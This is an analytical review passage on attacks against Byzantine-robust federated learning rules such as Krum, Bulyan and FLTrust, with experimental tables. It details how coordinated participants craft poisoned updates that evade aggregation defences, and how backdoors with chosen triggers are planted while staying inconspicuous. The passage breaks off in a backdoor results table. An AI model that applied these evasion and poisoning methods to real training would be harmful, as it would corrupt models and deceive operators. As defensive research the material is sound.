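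The trimmed mean is in between. Baruch and colleagues used a variant that averages the n − 2f values closest to the median. With ten attackers, it keeps 31 of the 51 values for each parameter. Because the malicious values lie only 1σ from the mean, all ten are usually among those 31. The 20 discarded values are then all honest, and most lie on the opposite side of the mean from the malicious ones. This raises the malicious share from a fifth to almost a third and skews the remaining honest values towards the malicious ones.

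Bulyan filters updates twice, and malicious updates tend to survive both stages. The Krum stage selects them because they have the lowest scores, which leaves ten malicious and 21 honest updates. For each parameter, the second stage averages the 11 values closest to the median, and more than half of these are typically malicious. Bulyan still limits the damage to about one standard deviation per parameter, as proved, but that is enough to ruin the model on CIFAR-10.

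The seven-participant example gives the same ranking. The honest mean is 1.02, the plain average is 0.94, the ordinary median is 0.90, the trimmed mean with τ = 2 is 0.88, and Krum's output is 0.75.

Averaging is still not a usable defence, because a single very long vector defeats it. Baruch and colleagues suggest that attackers who don't know the server's rule could have one participant send such a vector and the others send the small shift. The long vector would then defeat averaging, while Krum would discard it but choose a shifted one.

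#### What the reviewers objected to

A NeurIPS reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* (2019) asked whether its result was a tautology, since it shows that defences fail when their assumptions do. The reviewer suspected that honest updates vary too much for robust statistics to work and wanted the paper to examine this. In 2020, El-Mhamdi and colleagues measured this variance in 400 training runs under attack. In 394 of them, the honest updates never met the variance condition of Krum's original theorem. In the other six, they met it in at most 4 of 3,000 rounds. The condition is stricter than later proofs need, so these numbers alone don't imply that Krum must fail. But they do show that the attack exploits variance that is normal in training, at least in small image classifiers.

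Another reviewer thought the experiments were too simple, with three models, small datasets and one fixed set-up. The reviewer also pointed to DRACO, a defence that has several participants compute the same gradients so that the server can compare the copies. Even a small shift would show up, because honest copies should agree. But the server must give several participants the same data, which is possible in a data centre but defeats the purpose of federated learning.

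A third reviewer noted that the paper doesn't say whether the 12 malicious participants saw the honest updates during the tests. If they did, the experiments don't support the claim that attackers don't need to see them. The claim is still plausible for identical data. The mean of 12 independent updates has a twelfth of the squared noise of one update. At z = 1, using this mean raises the malicious update's squared distance only from 2dσ² to 2.08dσ², well below the threshold of 2.85dσ².

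### Reducing the honest noise

The limits on both attacks are multiples of σ, so larger batches and momentum help here as they do against reversed gradients. El Mhamdi and colleagues found that smaller batches strengthen the single-parameter attack. But larger batches soon become impractical. In the MNIST experiment, 51 participants with 83 images each already use 4,233 images per round. Reducing σ tenfold would take 423,300 images per round, seven times the size of the dataset.

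Momentum helps only if the participants apply it before the server selects an update. Engineers usually run momentum on the server. With plain averaging this makes no difference, because averaging across participants and summing over time can be done in either order. But Krum has to select an update before the server applies momentum, so it compares updates that carry the full noise of a single round.

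In the 2020 paper, each participant instead sends a weighted sum of its gradients, in which a gradient from k rounds ago has weight $\mu^k$. If the true gradient stays the same, its length in this sum grows by a factor of 1/(1 − μ), while the variance of the noise grows only by 1/(1 − μ²). The ratio of noise variance to squared gradient length therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{(1-\mu)^2}{1-\mu^2}=\frac{1-\mu}{1+\mu}.$$

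For μ = 0.9, the ratio falls to 1/19, so the noise becomes 4.4 times shorter relative to the gradient. For μ = 0.99, it becomes 14 times shorter. Attackers can still shift each parameter by the same number of standard deviations, but each standard deviation is now smaller relative to the gradient.

This gain depends on the gradient keeping its direction. If the gradient reverses, as it may near a minimum, old gradients cancel new ones and the ratio can get worse than without momentum. El-Mhamdi and colleagues found that agreement between successive gradients in their runs grew for about a dozen rounds, then swung between positive and negative. Smaller steps help, because the gradient then changes less from round to round.

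#### Tests of participant momentum

El-Mhamdi and colleagues trained 440 models, using five random seeds for each of 88 set-ups. They attacked Krum, the coordinate-wise median and Bulyan with the shift from *A Little Is Enough* (z = 1.5) and with inner product manipulation (−0.1g). They use the name "Krum" for Multi-Krum with m = n − f − 2.

On MNIST with 12 attackers among 51 participants, the shift lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points when momentum was on the server, and by about one point with participant momentum and Bulyan. The largest improvement from participant momentum was about 50 points, for the median on CIFAR-10 with 5 attackers among 25 participants, and the smallest was about five points, on MNIST with 24 attackers among 51. Participant momentum improved accuracy throughout, except for Krum against inner product manipulation when there were as many attackers as Krum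 permits (24 of 51 participants on MNIST, 11 of 25 on CIFAR-10).

With server momentum, Krum reached about 80% accuracy on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues say this confirms the earlier results. The MNIST match is surprising because their Multi-Krum averages 37 updates, of which at most 12 are malicious, so the shift should shrink from 1.5σ to about 0.5σ. Baruch and colleagues still had 89% accuracy with a shift of that size. The larger step size, 0.5 instead of 0.1, may explain part of the difference.

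These are strong results for participant momentum, and the five seeds make them more reliable than most in this field. But the attackers used fixed values of z and ε from earlier papers and did not adapt to the defence. The tests also don't show how much momentum helps the original Krum, which passes on the whole shift whenever it picks a malicious update.

### Clipping around the previous output

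Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a different remedy in 2021, centred clipping. It starts from the observation that a small bias is hard to see within one round but adds up over many, so the server should use what it knows from earlier rounds. The server keeps its previous output v, shortens each participant's difference from v to a maximum length τ, and averages the results:

$$F = v+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(V_i-v)\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\tau}{\|V_i-v\|}\Big).$$

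This rule dilutes each update, as plain averaging does, and removes the advantage of sending a long vector. It doesn't try to identify malicious updates. It resembles the rescaling in *Covenant-72B*, except that it measures length from the previous output instead of from zero. The server needs n distances per round instead of n(n − 1)/2.

The distance model gives an idea of how well this works. Suppose τ equals the typical honest noise, 10 units in the million-parameter model, and 12 of 51 participants push in the same direction every round. Each can move the output by at most 10/51 of a unit per round. Part of this displacement carries over through v, but the honest updates pull the output back towards g, so it settles about 3.2 units away. Under Krum, the same attackers could move the output by 13.6 units. A lone attacker could move it by only about 0.2 units, compared with 10 under Krum.

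If the attackers put the 3.2 units into a single parameter, they can still move it by 320σ, and this margin grows with √d as before. If they spread the 3.2 units over all parameters, they can move each by 0.32σ, slightly more than the 0.2σ shift that made plain averaging lose 28% of its accuracy on CIFAR-10. So clipping alone is not enough on a task that sensitive. Participant momentum helps by reducing σ, which allows a smaller τ, and by making updates change slowly, which keeps v close to g.

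The estimate is also optimistic because the server doesn't know σ. If τ is too large, attackers can move the output proportionally farther. If τ is too small, the server shortens honest updates too, and the output lags behind the gradient.

### Comparing layers or angles

*Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) changes what Krum compares. In the layerwise version, the server runs Krum separately on each layer of the network and joins the winning layers, even if they come from different participants. In the cosine version, the server shortens any update longer than the median length, then compares the angles between updates. The full proposal combines both versions.

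Applying the rule to each layer separately limits the single-parameter attack, because the margin then depends on the size of the layer. One of their networks has about 600 parameters in its first layer and 1.6 million in its largest. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, the distance model's margin in the first layer falls from more than 1,700σ to 33σ. In the largest layer it barely changes, so an attacker would choose a parameter there. Working by layer does not affect the attack that shifts every parameter by z standard deviations, because the ratio of (1 + z²)dσ² to 2dσ² is the same for any d.

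Layerwise aggregation can't improve Krum's theoretical guarantee, although García-Márquez and colleagues argue that it does. In the original theorem, sin α is η·√d·σ/‖g‖. A layer has a smaller d than the whole model, but its gradient is also shorter. The ratio dσ²/‖g‖² for the whole model is a weighted average of the layers' ratios, so the largest layer ratio is at least as large as the whole model's. The layerwise guarantee depends on the layer with that largest ratio.

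Comparing angles helps against reversed gradients, because they point the wrong way at any length and scaling them down no longer hides them. In the distance model with 12 attackers among 51 participants, a reversed gradient passes only when ‖g‖ is below about 0.31 times the honest noise, compared with 1.24 times for −0.1g under ordinary Krum.

Measuring angles instead of Euclidean distances makes little difference against the shift in *A Little Is Enough*. If the shift is roughly perpendicular to the gradient, the angle between the malicious update and an honest one is smaller than the angle between two honest ones whenever z is below 1, the same limit as for Euclidean distance. García-Márquez and colleagues note that the two measures rank vectors of equal length identically.

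In experiments on four image datasets, the combined version raised Krum's accuracy by up to 16 percentage points. All the attackers trained on images with random labels, which produces more or less random updates, so these tests don't cover attacks whose updates lie close to the honest ones. The attack had almost no effect even on ordinary Krum. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, with each celebrity's images held by one participant, Krum's accuracy averaged 72.4% without attackers and 72.3% with them, while the combined version averaged 88.5% and 88.7%.

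The gain is therefore in ordinary training, not in resistance to attack. The same is true of their Bulyan results on CIFAR-10, where cosine distance raised accuracy from about 83% to 95% with or without attackers. The rule they tested as Bulyan averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, but it omits the stage that checks individual parameters, which is the part of Bulyan that stops the single-parameter attack.

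## How much more does an attacker gain by optimising against the rule?

In *A Little Is Enough*, the attackers fix the size of their deviation in advance, for example at z = 1.5. If it is too small, they give up some of the distance that Krum would have tolerated, and if it is too large, Krum rejects their update. Attackers who optimise fix only a harmful direction p. In each round, as in the single-parameter attack, they look for the largest step γ along it that the rule still accepts:

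$$\max_{\gamma}\ \gamma\quad\text{such that the rule accepts}\quad B=c+\gamma\,p .$$

Here B is the vector that all malicious participants send, and c is a starting point such as the mean of the honest updates.

Under the distance model, with 12 attackers among 51 participants, Krum selects any vector that the attackers all submit if it is within 1.36 · √d·σ of the true gradient g. This limit is the same in every direction, but the direction can greatly affect the model, so attackers can gain both by using the full distance and by choosing the direction well.

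### Fang's attack on Krum

Fang and colleagues define harm as movement against the direction in which the model would otherwise have changed. In this section, updates are changes to the model, so g stands for the average change that honest participants would send. Let F be the rule's output without an attack and F′ its output under attack. For each parameter j, $s_j$ is +1 if F would increase the parameter and −1 if F would decrease it. The attackers choose their f updates to maximise

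$$s^{T}(F-F')=\sum_{j} s_j\,(F_j-F'_j).$$

Krum outputs one of the updates it receives, so the attackers try to make it output one of theirs. Fang and colleagues simplify the search by considering only vectors of the form B = −λs, which push every parameter the wrong way by the same amount. They then look for the largest λ for which Krum selects B.

All the attackers send nearly the same vector, B, so that f − 1 of each copy's nearest neighbours are other copies. With 100 participants and 20 attackers, B then has to be close to only 59 honest updates instead of 78. In the distance model, this raises the permitted distance between B and g from 1.0 to 1.28 times √d·σ. In the experiments, the copies differ by tiny random amounts because a server could easily spot exact duplicates.

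Sometimes no λ works, because −λs starts from zero and uses part of the permitted distance to cancel g. If 12 of 51 participants are malicious, the distance model has no solution once g is longer than 1.36 times the typical noise. The seven-participant example has no solution either, because Krum rejects every negative value there. When g is much shorter than the noise, λ can reach about 1.36σ in every parameter.

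#### Full and partial knowledge

Attackers with full knowledge can check whether Krum would select B. Attackers with partial knowledge estimate s from the mean of the updates their own machines would have sent honestly, and use those updates in place of the honest participants' updates when they search for λ.

Fang and colleagues tested both versions with 20 attackers among 100 participants and moderately different data on each machine. The server knew the number of attackers. The table gives error rates, averaged over 50 trials.

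| Data and model | Krum, no attack | Krum, partial | Krum, full | Trimmed mean, full | Median, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.32 |
| Fashion-MNIST, neural network | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images), neural network | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
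| Breast cancer data, neural network | 0.03 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

On Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes, an error rate of 0.90 is no better than guessing. Against Krum, an attacker with partial knowledge does almost as well as one with full knowledge. One reason may be that without an attack Krum would output a single noisy update, so even a fully informed attacker derives s from one noisy vector. With partial knowledge, the 20 attackers can average their own updates to get a cleaner estimate of the direction of g.

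As a control, Fang and colleagues had the attackers send random vectors drawn from a distribution fitted to the honest updates. These had no effect on Krum, with error rates of 0.13 and 0.10 on MNIST, because they had no consistent direction. The attackers' choice of direction hardly matters against Krum, as long as they keep to it. When they shifted all parameters in the same direction, regardless of s, the error rate with logistic regression was 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the directed attack.

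The attack is also hard to notice from the training curve, because the training error still falls until the model converges and the operator sees no sudden jump that would justify rolling back. When the attacker had partial knowledge, keeping the best model from the whole run instead of the last one lowered the error rate only from 0.75 to 0.69.

#### Transfer to other rules

Attacks fitted to one rule sometimes work against another. On MNIST with logistic regression, the attack fitted to Krum raised Bulyan's error rate from 0.14 to 0.36 with partial knowledge and 0.38 with full knowledge. It transfers because Bulyan's first stage is Krum. The same attack raised the trimmed mean's error rate only from 0.12 to 0.15.

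An attack fitted to the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum. In the partial-knowledge version, the attacker sets each parameter three to four standard deviations from the mean, beyond nearly all the honest values. In the distance model, the squared distance from such a vector to an honest update is about 13dσ², far above Krum's threshold of 2.64dσ² for these numbers.

### Min-Max and Min-Sum

An attacker who doesn't know the rule can still guess that it rejects updates too far from the others. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, turn this guess into two attacks, each with a constraint that involves only the honest updates. In both attacks, B is the mean of the honest updates plus γp, and the attackers look for the largest γ that meets the constraint.

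Min-Max requires B to be no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other:

$$\max_{i}\|B-V_i\|\;\le\;\max_{i,j}\|V_i-V_j\| .$$

Min-Sum limits the total squared distance from B to the honest updates to the largest such total for any honest update:

$$\sum_{i}\|B-V_i\|^2\;\le\;\max_{i}\sum_{j}\|V_i-V_j\|^2 .$$

The barycentre identity from the section on Krum's design simplifies Min-Sum. Each side is the number of honest updates times a squared distance from their mean $\bar V$, plus the same constant. The constraint is therefore equivalent to

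$$\|B-\bar V\|\;\le\;\max_i\|V_i-\bar V\| ,$$

so B may be as far from the honest mean as the most remote honest update.

In the distance model, the squared distance from B to an honest update is about dσ² + γ² if p has length 1, and the squared distance between two honest updates is about 2dσ². Min-Max therefore allows γ² up to about dσ², the honest spread, and Min-Sum allows almost the same. In the million-parameter model, both let attackers move 10 units from the honest mean, or 1σ in every parameter. If 12 of 51 participants are malicious, attackers who know the rule is Krum can move 13.6 units, so not knowing the rule reduces the distance by about a quarter.

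In the seven-participant example, the honest values are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02. Attackers who push downwards can send 0.70 under Min-Max and 0.64 under Min-Sum. Krum outputs 0.7 in both cases, but under Min-Sum the 0.7 comes from the honest participant, because 0.64 is slightly too far from the other values for Krum to select.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr describe Min-Sum as stricter than Min-Max, but it isn't in this example. Min-Sum can be much stricter when honest updates disagree along some line. If two of them lie on opposite sides of the mean at distance r, and no other is farther out, Min-Sum allows a step of r. Min-Max can allow up to 1.73r at right angles to that line, but Krum may not select an update that far out.

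### What optimising gained in the experiments

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared these attacks with Fang's, *A Little Is Enough* and their own attack fitted to Krum. Their attack starts from the honest mean, so it uses no distance to cancel g, and it searches more finely for the largest γ. In each test, 20% of the participants were malicious and saw all honest updates. Purchase is a set of shopping records with 100 classes. The table gives the percentage points of accuracy lost under Krum, averaged over three runs.

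| Data and model | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang | Fitted to Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 9.9 | 17.4 | 30.1 | 21.8 | 43.6 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 24.1 | 9.7 | 28.7 | 21.1 | 49.1 |
| MNIST | 12.4 | 0.1 | 28.5 | 20.5 | 33.9 |
| Purchase | −15.8 | 60.6 | 59.1 | 6.0 | 61.3 |
| FEMNIST | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 18.3 | 30.0 |

The attack fitted to Krum did the most damage in every row, at least 1.6 times as much as Fang's. On CIFAR-10 it cut the model's accuracy to about 10%, which is chance level. The ranking of the other attacks changes from row to row. Min-Max removed nearly all of the Purchase model's accuracy but had almost no effect on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 it did more damage than *A Little Is Enough* with one network and less with the other.

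We would expect these reversals from Krum because it outputs a single update, and small differences in how honest updates scatter can decide whether that update is malicious. Multi-Krum averages many updates, and its results vary less. On MNIST, Min-Max reduced Multi-Krum's accuracy by 16.3 points and Min-Sum reduced it by 13.2.

*A Little Is Enough* raised accuracy on Purchase by 15.8 points, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr attribute to regularisation by small amounts of noise. Another possible explanation is that the attackers' vector contains much less noise than the single honest update Krum would otherwise pass on. With a fifth of the participants malicious, the attack's formula gives a z of only about 0.5, so the attackers send something close to the honest mean.

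#### Choosing the direction

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tried three directions for the attack: against the mean of the honest updates, against the sign of that mean in every parameter, and against the standard deviation of each parameter. On MNIST, the attack fitted to Krum lowered accuracy by 24.1 points when it used the sign direction, but raised it by 4.7 points when it used the mean direction. On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet and Multi-Krum, the standard-deviation direction lowered accuracy by 36.8 points, and the other two lowered it by 14.2 and 16.3. The directions ranked the same in small simulations as in the full experiments, so attackers can find the best one for a task by simulating the attack on their own data.

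#### Fewer attackers, less knowledge

On CIFAR-10 with AlexNet, 5% of the participants were enough to reduce the accuracy of a model trained with Krum to chance. That is two or three machines out of 50, which supports the earlier claim that a very small group can control Krum's output on identical data.

In that setting, attackers who saw only their own updates did almost as much damage, causing a loss of 43.1 points instead of 43.6. The restriction mattered more with VGG11, where the loss fell from 49.1 points to 32.2, and on FEMNIST, where it fell from 30.0 to 2.9. FEMNIST assigns each participant one person's handwriting, so attackers can infer little about everyone else's updates from their own.

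Random sampling also weakens the attacks. When the server drew 10 of the 50 participants per round, the loss under Krum fell from 43.6 to 34.0 points for attackers with full knowledge and from 43.1 to 15.8 for those with partial knowledge. About 8% of such rounds contain no attacker, and another 27% contain only one, who has a single update to estimate g and σ from.

### Attackers who don't coordinate

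All of these attacks assume the malicious participants agree on a common vector. *XFED* (April 2026) argues that this is unrealistic at scale, because the attacker would have to run a botnet whose traffic firewalls could detect. In its own attack, each compromised machine works alone. It trains honestly, then moves the result in a harmful direction by a distance estimated from how far the global model moved in earlier rounds.

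In the published formula for the stronger of two variants, each attacker moves against its whole local model, not just the change it made in that round. Most of that local model is the global model that every participant received. Taken literally, the formula therefore makes seemingly independent attackers push in nearly the same direction without exchanging a message.

Attackers who don't coordinate are still at a disadvantage, because each one's update keeps its own noise. In the distance model, an uncoordinated update with an added shift of length μ is at a squared distance of 2dσ² + μ² from an honest update, while two honest updates are only 2dσ² apart. Krum should therefore always select an honest update.

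*XFED* tested Multi-Krum but not the original Krum. Its main table gives the accuracy drop from each attack in percentage points, averaged over the last 10% of training rounds, with 20% of the participants malicious. The next table compares these results with those of Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, who used the best accuracy reached during training. All attackers here see at most their own group's updates, and both sets of CIFAR-10 results come from 50 participants training AlexNet.

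| Test under Multi-Krum | *A Little Is Enough* | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Fang | *XFED* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 19.7 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 11.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, *XFED* | 22.4 | 20.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| MNIST, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr | 3.3 | 15.0 | 12.6 | 10.6 | – |
| MNIST, *XFED* | 7.7 | 9.1 | 10.3 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

Min-Max was the strongest attack on CIFAR-10 in one paper but was weaker than the much simpler *A Little Is Enough* in the other, although the set-ups look alike. The ranking evidently depends on details such as the training schedule and the accuracy measure, so any claim that one attack is stronger than another should include the setting.

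*XFED* claims that its attack beats the others in almost all cases. This overstates its results against Multi-Krum, where it leads by 0.6 points on MNIST and comes second on CIFAR-10. Its large gains are against newer defences. On MNIST, it lowered accuracy by about 80 points under clipped clustering, SignGuard and FLAME, but by only 12.5 under Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum, a rule from 2017, did much better than several of its successors, as the distance calculation would suggest for attackers who keep their own noise.

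### Defences as boundaries

*Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes every defence by the boundary it draws around acceptable updates. With a hard boundary, the server ignores any update outside it. The paper puts Multi-Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan in this class. A semi-soft boundary reduces the weight of suspicious updates according to some feature, such as their similarity to other updates. A soft boundary reduces weights through a smooth function.

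The classes are somewhat loose, since Zhao and colleagues count plain averaging as a soft boundary even though it doesn't reduce the weight of suspicious updates. But the idea explains what the optimised attacks have in common. An update just inside a hard boundary has the same influence as one in the middle, so attackers do best by placing their updates there. Zhao and colleagues' own attack searches for updates near the boundary and changes their direction slightly, with the deviations intended to add up over many rounds.

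The experiments used 1,000 simulated participants on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 3,400 on Fashion-MNIST, with 10% drawn in each round. The table gives the model's error rate under Multi-Krum. FedPerturb, a 2023 attack, changes only some of the parameters.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough* | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Min-Max | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.90 |
| Min-Sum | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.76 |
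| FedPerturb | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

The new attack is the strongest on MNIST, but Min-Max is on CIFAR-10, where it does nearly twice as much damage as the new attack and reduces the model to guessing. Zhao and colleagues do not state what share of the participants was malicious, so these error rates can't be compared directly with those in the other papers.

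They attribute the weakness of most attacks to the low probability that the server selects malicious participants in a given round, but this can't be the whole explanation. If the server draws 100 of 1,000 participants at random, the malicious share of the draw will on average match the share in the population. Sampling matters more when the server draws only a few participants, as in the test with 10 out of 50, or when very few participants are malicious.

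### Looking for the direction of the attack

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also proposed a defence, Divide-and-Conquer. It starts from the observation that harmful updates must differ from the honest ones in some particular direction, even if their total distance is unremarkable. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It picks a random sample of the parameters and subtracts the mean of the updates.
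2. It finds the direction in which the updates vary most.
3. It scores each update by its squared distance from the mean along that direction, and discards those with the highest scores.
4. It may repeat this with other samples of parameters. It then averages the updates that survived every time.

Sampling keeps the second step affordable for large models.

Their theory explains why this can succeed where Krum fails. Suppose a share ε of the updates is malicious, and neither the malicious nor the honest updates have a variance above σ² in any direction. The server can then separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. With 12 attackers among 51 participants, this requires a distance of at least about 5σ, which is 0.05 units in the million-parameter model. Min-Max moves 10 units, and the attack fitted to Krum moves up to 13.6.

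This limit does not depend on the number of parameters d. Krum adds up the noise from all directions, so a common shift is hard to detect against a total of dσ². Along the direction of the shift, honest updates vary by only about σ, so a group of attackers all 1,000σ away stands out clearly. With only 51 updates, the server's estimate of that direction is also noisy, so the real limit is higher than 5σ but still far below 1,000σ.

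In the experiments on identical data, 20% of the participants were malicious and saw all honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also designed an attack against Divide-and-Conquer, and it was the strongest attack on that rule in each of these tasks. With AlexNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under Divide-and-Conquer never fell below 61.5%, while accuracy under Multi-Krum, the best of the earlier rules, fell to 30.8%. The advantage was small on easier tasks. On MNIST, the worst attack reduced accuracy by 1.9 points, compared with 2.5 for the best earlier rule.

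#### Where it fails

Honest participants with different data also differ in particular directions, so the direction of greatest variation may be unrelated to the attack. On FEMNIST, Min-Sum lowered the accuracy of Divide-and-Conquer from 86.6% to 7.3% when the attackers knew the honest updates. No attack lowered accuracy by more than 12.7 points when the attackers didn't know those updates.

The random sample creates another gap, which the tests did not cover. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr sampled 10,000 parameters once per round, and their MNIST network has about 407,000. If an attack put its whole deviation into one parameter, like the attack that led to Bulyan, the sample would include that parameter in only about one round in 40. In the other rounds, the malicious updates would look like the honest mean and pass. Averaging would dilute the deviation, but it could still be hundreds of times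 σ.

The attack from Zhao and colleagues also did well against Divide-and-Conquer, with error rates of 0.49 on MNIST and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.04 and 0.23 for Min-Max. This is evidence that the defence doesn't hold against every later attack, but without the number of attackers, it is unclear how many were needed.

### Giving the server its own data

Each of the defences above compares participants only with each other. A server with some data of its own can also check updates independently. Fang and colleagues tested this with 100 validation examples. The server measured how much including each update raised the model's error or loss on those examples, then removed the worst updates before running the usual rule. Combining both measures lowered Krum's error rate under the Krum attack from 0.72 to 0.48, still more than three times the rate without an attack.

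Shejwalkar and Houmansadr consider this defence fundamentally broken. If all attackers send enormous vectors, the robust rule ignores them whether or not the server leaves one out. Every update then seems to have the same effect on the validation examples, so the server can't tell which ones to remove. In their tests on MNIST, this attack reduced accuracy by 84.2 points. But enormous vectors do harm only if the server averages the remaining updates. Fang and colleagues instead apply the robust rule again to those updates, which should discard such vectors.

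FLTrust, which Cao, Fang and two colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the server's data more directly. The server computes an update on a small trusted dataset and filters out client updates that deviate from the direction of its own. *XFED* found FLTrust to be the most consistent defence. The worst attack lowered accuracy by 8.3 points on MNIST and 9.4 on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.5 and 22.4 under Multi-Krum.

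The trusted data must resemble the participants' data. When *XFED* increased the trusted dataset's class bias from 0.1 to 0.7, accuracy on Purchase fell from 73.9% to 61.9%. *XFED* also objects that federated learning forbids the server to store participants' data, but an operator could write or buy a few hundred examples instead of collecting them from participants. This is easy for handwritten digits but harder for hospital records. The validator in *Covenant-72B* relies on a similar check.

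### How many attackers are realistic?

Nearly all of these results assume that about 20% of participants are malicious. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used that figure in their attack paper. They later co-wrote *Back to the Drawing Board*, which concludes that plain averaging is good enough if at most 0.01% of phones send manipulated updates.

*XFED* rejects that conclusion because malware can spread through malicious apps or compromised software updates and then act on each phone without further instructions. This answers the objection that coordination is too expensive, but malware would still have to infect 200,000 of a million phones to reach 20%. On MNIST, *XFED* reports that its attack broke several defences with 5% of participants, but this is 500 times the share in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Most of *XFED*'s tests also simulate small groups of organisations, and the paper says that breaching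 several well-protected organisations is extremely difficult.

An attacker can reach a large share of participants more easily by registering fake ones. *XFED* tested two attacks designed for this purpose, MPAF and PoisonedFL, and neither lowered accuracy by more than 6.5 points under Multi-Krum on MNIST or CIFAR-10. This is only modestly reassuring, because an attacker with fake participants and suitable data could use Min-Max instead.

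Attackers who can only tamper with training data achieve much less. Fang and colleagues ran a graphics processor for ten days to produce 240 poisoned examples for a reduced version of MNIST. These examples raised Krum's error rate from 0.23 to at most 0.25, while the group's own attack, which isn't limited to training data, raised it to 0.85 when the attacker had partial knowledge.

The objection about the number of attackers is stronger for close attacks than for crude ones, because a close attack has to push the model repeatedly over many rounds. If 0.01% of participants are malicious and each round has 50 participants, an attacker appears only about once in 200 rounds. In the million-parameter model, the attacker contributes one push of 10 units in that time, while the honest noise adds up to about 140 units before multiplying by the step size. If 5% of participants are malicious, 92%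 of rounds contain at least one attacker, so the pushes can accumulate.

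## Does Krum keep backdoors out?

An untargeted close attack does visible harm only if it pushes the model the same way for many rounds. A backdoor needs less pushing because the model only has to learn one extra rule, such as "an image with a white square in the corner shows a zero". Honest participants have few or no inputs with the trigger, so little in their updates counteracts the rule. Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that modern networks have enough spare capacity to store it.

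A backdoored update mostly trains the model on the ordinary task, so it resembles an honest update. The backdoor adds a deviation that averaging would dilute, but Krum passes it on in full if it selects the malicious update.

Krum's guarantees don't rule out backdoors. They say that training reaches a region where the loss is almost flat, and a backdoored model can lie in that region because its loss on ordinary data is low. Its deviation may also fall within the distance the guarantees allow. Krum's designers wanted to stop attackers from preventing convergence, but a backdoor attacker wants training to converge. The NeurIPS meta-reviewer of the paper by Baruch and colleagues made a similar point, asking for a clearer threat model because some of the rules they attacked might still be robust in their original setting.

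### Planting the trigger without standing out

If attackers train hard on triggered examples, their update moves away from the honest ones and Krum rejects it. If they stay too close, the model doesn't learn the trigger. Bagdasaryan and colleagues wrote this trade-off into the loss that the attacker minimises, in an attack they called constrain-and-scale:

$$L=\alpha\,L_{\text{class}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}} .$$

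$L_{\text{class}}$ measures errors on a mix of ordinary and triggered examples. $L_{\text{ano}}$ measures how unusual the update would look to the server, for example by its distance from the current model. A larger α gives more weight to the backdoor and less to concealment.

Some backdoors require moving the model a much shorter distance than others. In one experiment, the attacker trained a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with a chosen word, and the length of the required update depended on the wording.

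| Last word of the trigger | Word to predict | Length of the update |
|---|---|---|
| is | palatable | 89.5 |
| is | delicious | 53.3 |
| is | amazing | 37.3 |
| tastes | delicious | 26.7 |

Backdoors with rare triggers and common completions need the shortest updates, so an attacker who doesn't care about the exact wording can choose one of these. Planting several backdoors at once makes the update longer.

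These lengths include a factor of 80, which the attacker applied so that the backdoor would survive averaging. Krum doesn't average, so the attacker can drop the factor, and the same four backdoors then need updates only 0.3 to 1.1 units long. This is the main reason Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that Krum makes backdoor attacks much easier.

The other reason is that Krum favors updates near the middle of the group. Near convergence, honest updates scatter in all directions around a mean close to zero, so a backdoored model that barely differs from the current one produces an update in the middle of them. Krum selects the zero vectors of crashed machines for the same reason. In a single-round test with 1,000 participants, attackers who controlled a tiny fraction of them had a high probability of being selected. A single round can't show how long a backdoor lasts under Krum.

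Multi-Krum averages m updates, so attackers again have to scale up their updates, but not by much. With 12 attackers among 51 participants and m = 39, they need a factor of 39/12, or about 3.3, if Multi-Krum keeps all 12 of their updates. Under plain averaging they would need 4.3.

Staying close can also weaken the backdoor after the attack. An attacker who trains with small steps finds a backdoored model near the current one, but most of the models around that backdoored model don't contain the backdoor. In the image experiments, which used averaging, honest updates in the next rounds moved the model away and the backdoor's success rate fell, then rose again as training continued. Larger steps avoid this drop but produce a more unusual update.

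### Backdoors under Krum in 2019

Baruch and colleagues used a similar loss and added a cap that keeps each parameter within z standard deviations of the attackers' estimate of the mean. They set z to 0.2 for the backdoor, compared with 1 or 1.5 in their untargeted attack. The trigger was a bright 5 × 5 pixel square in the upper left corner, and the attackers wanted the model to label every image with it as class 0. The results below are in percent, with 12 of the 51 participants malicious.

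| Rule | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging, no attack | 96.1 | – | 59.6 | – |
| Averaging | 96.0 | 36.9 | 59.1 | 7.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 95.3 | 100 | 55.6 | 80.7 |
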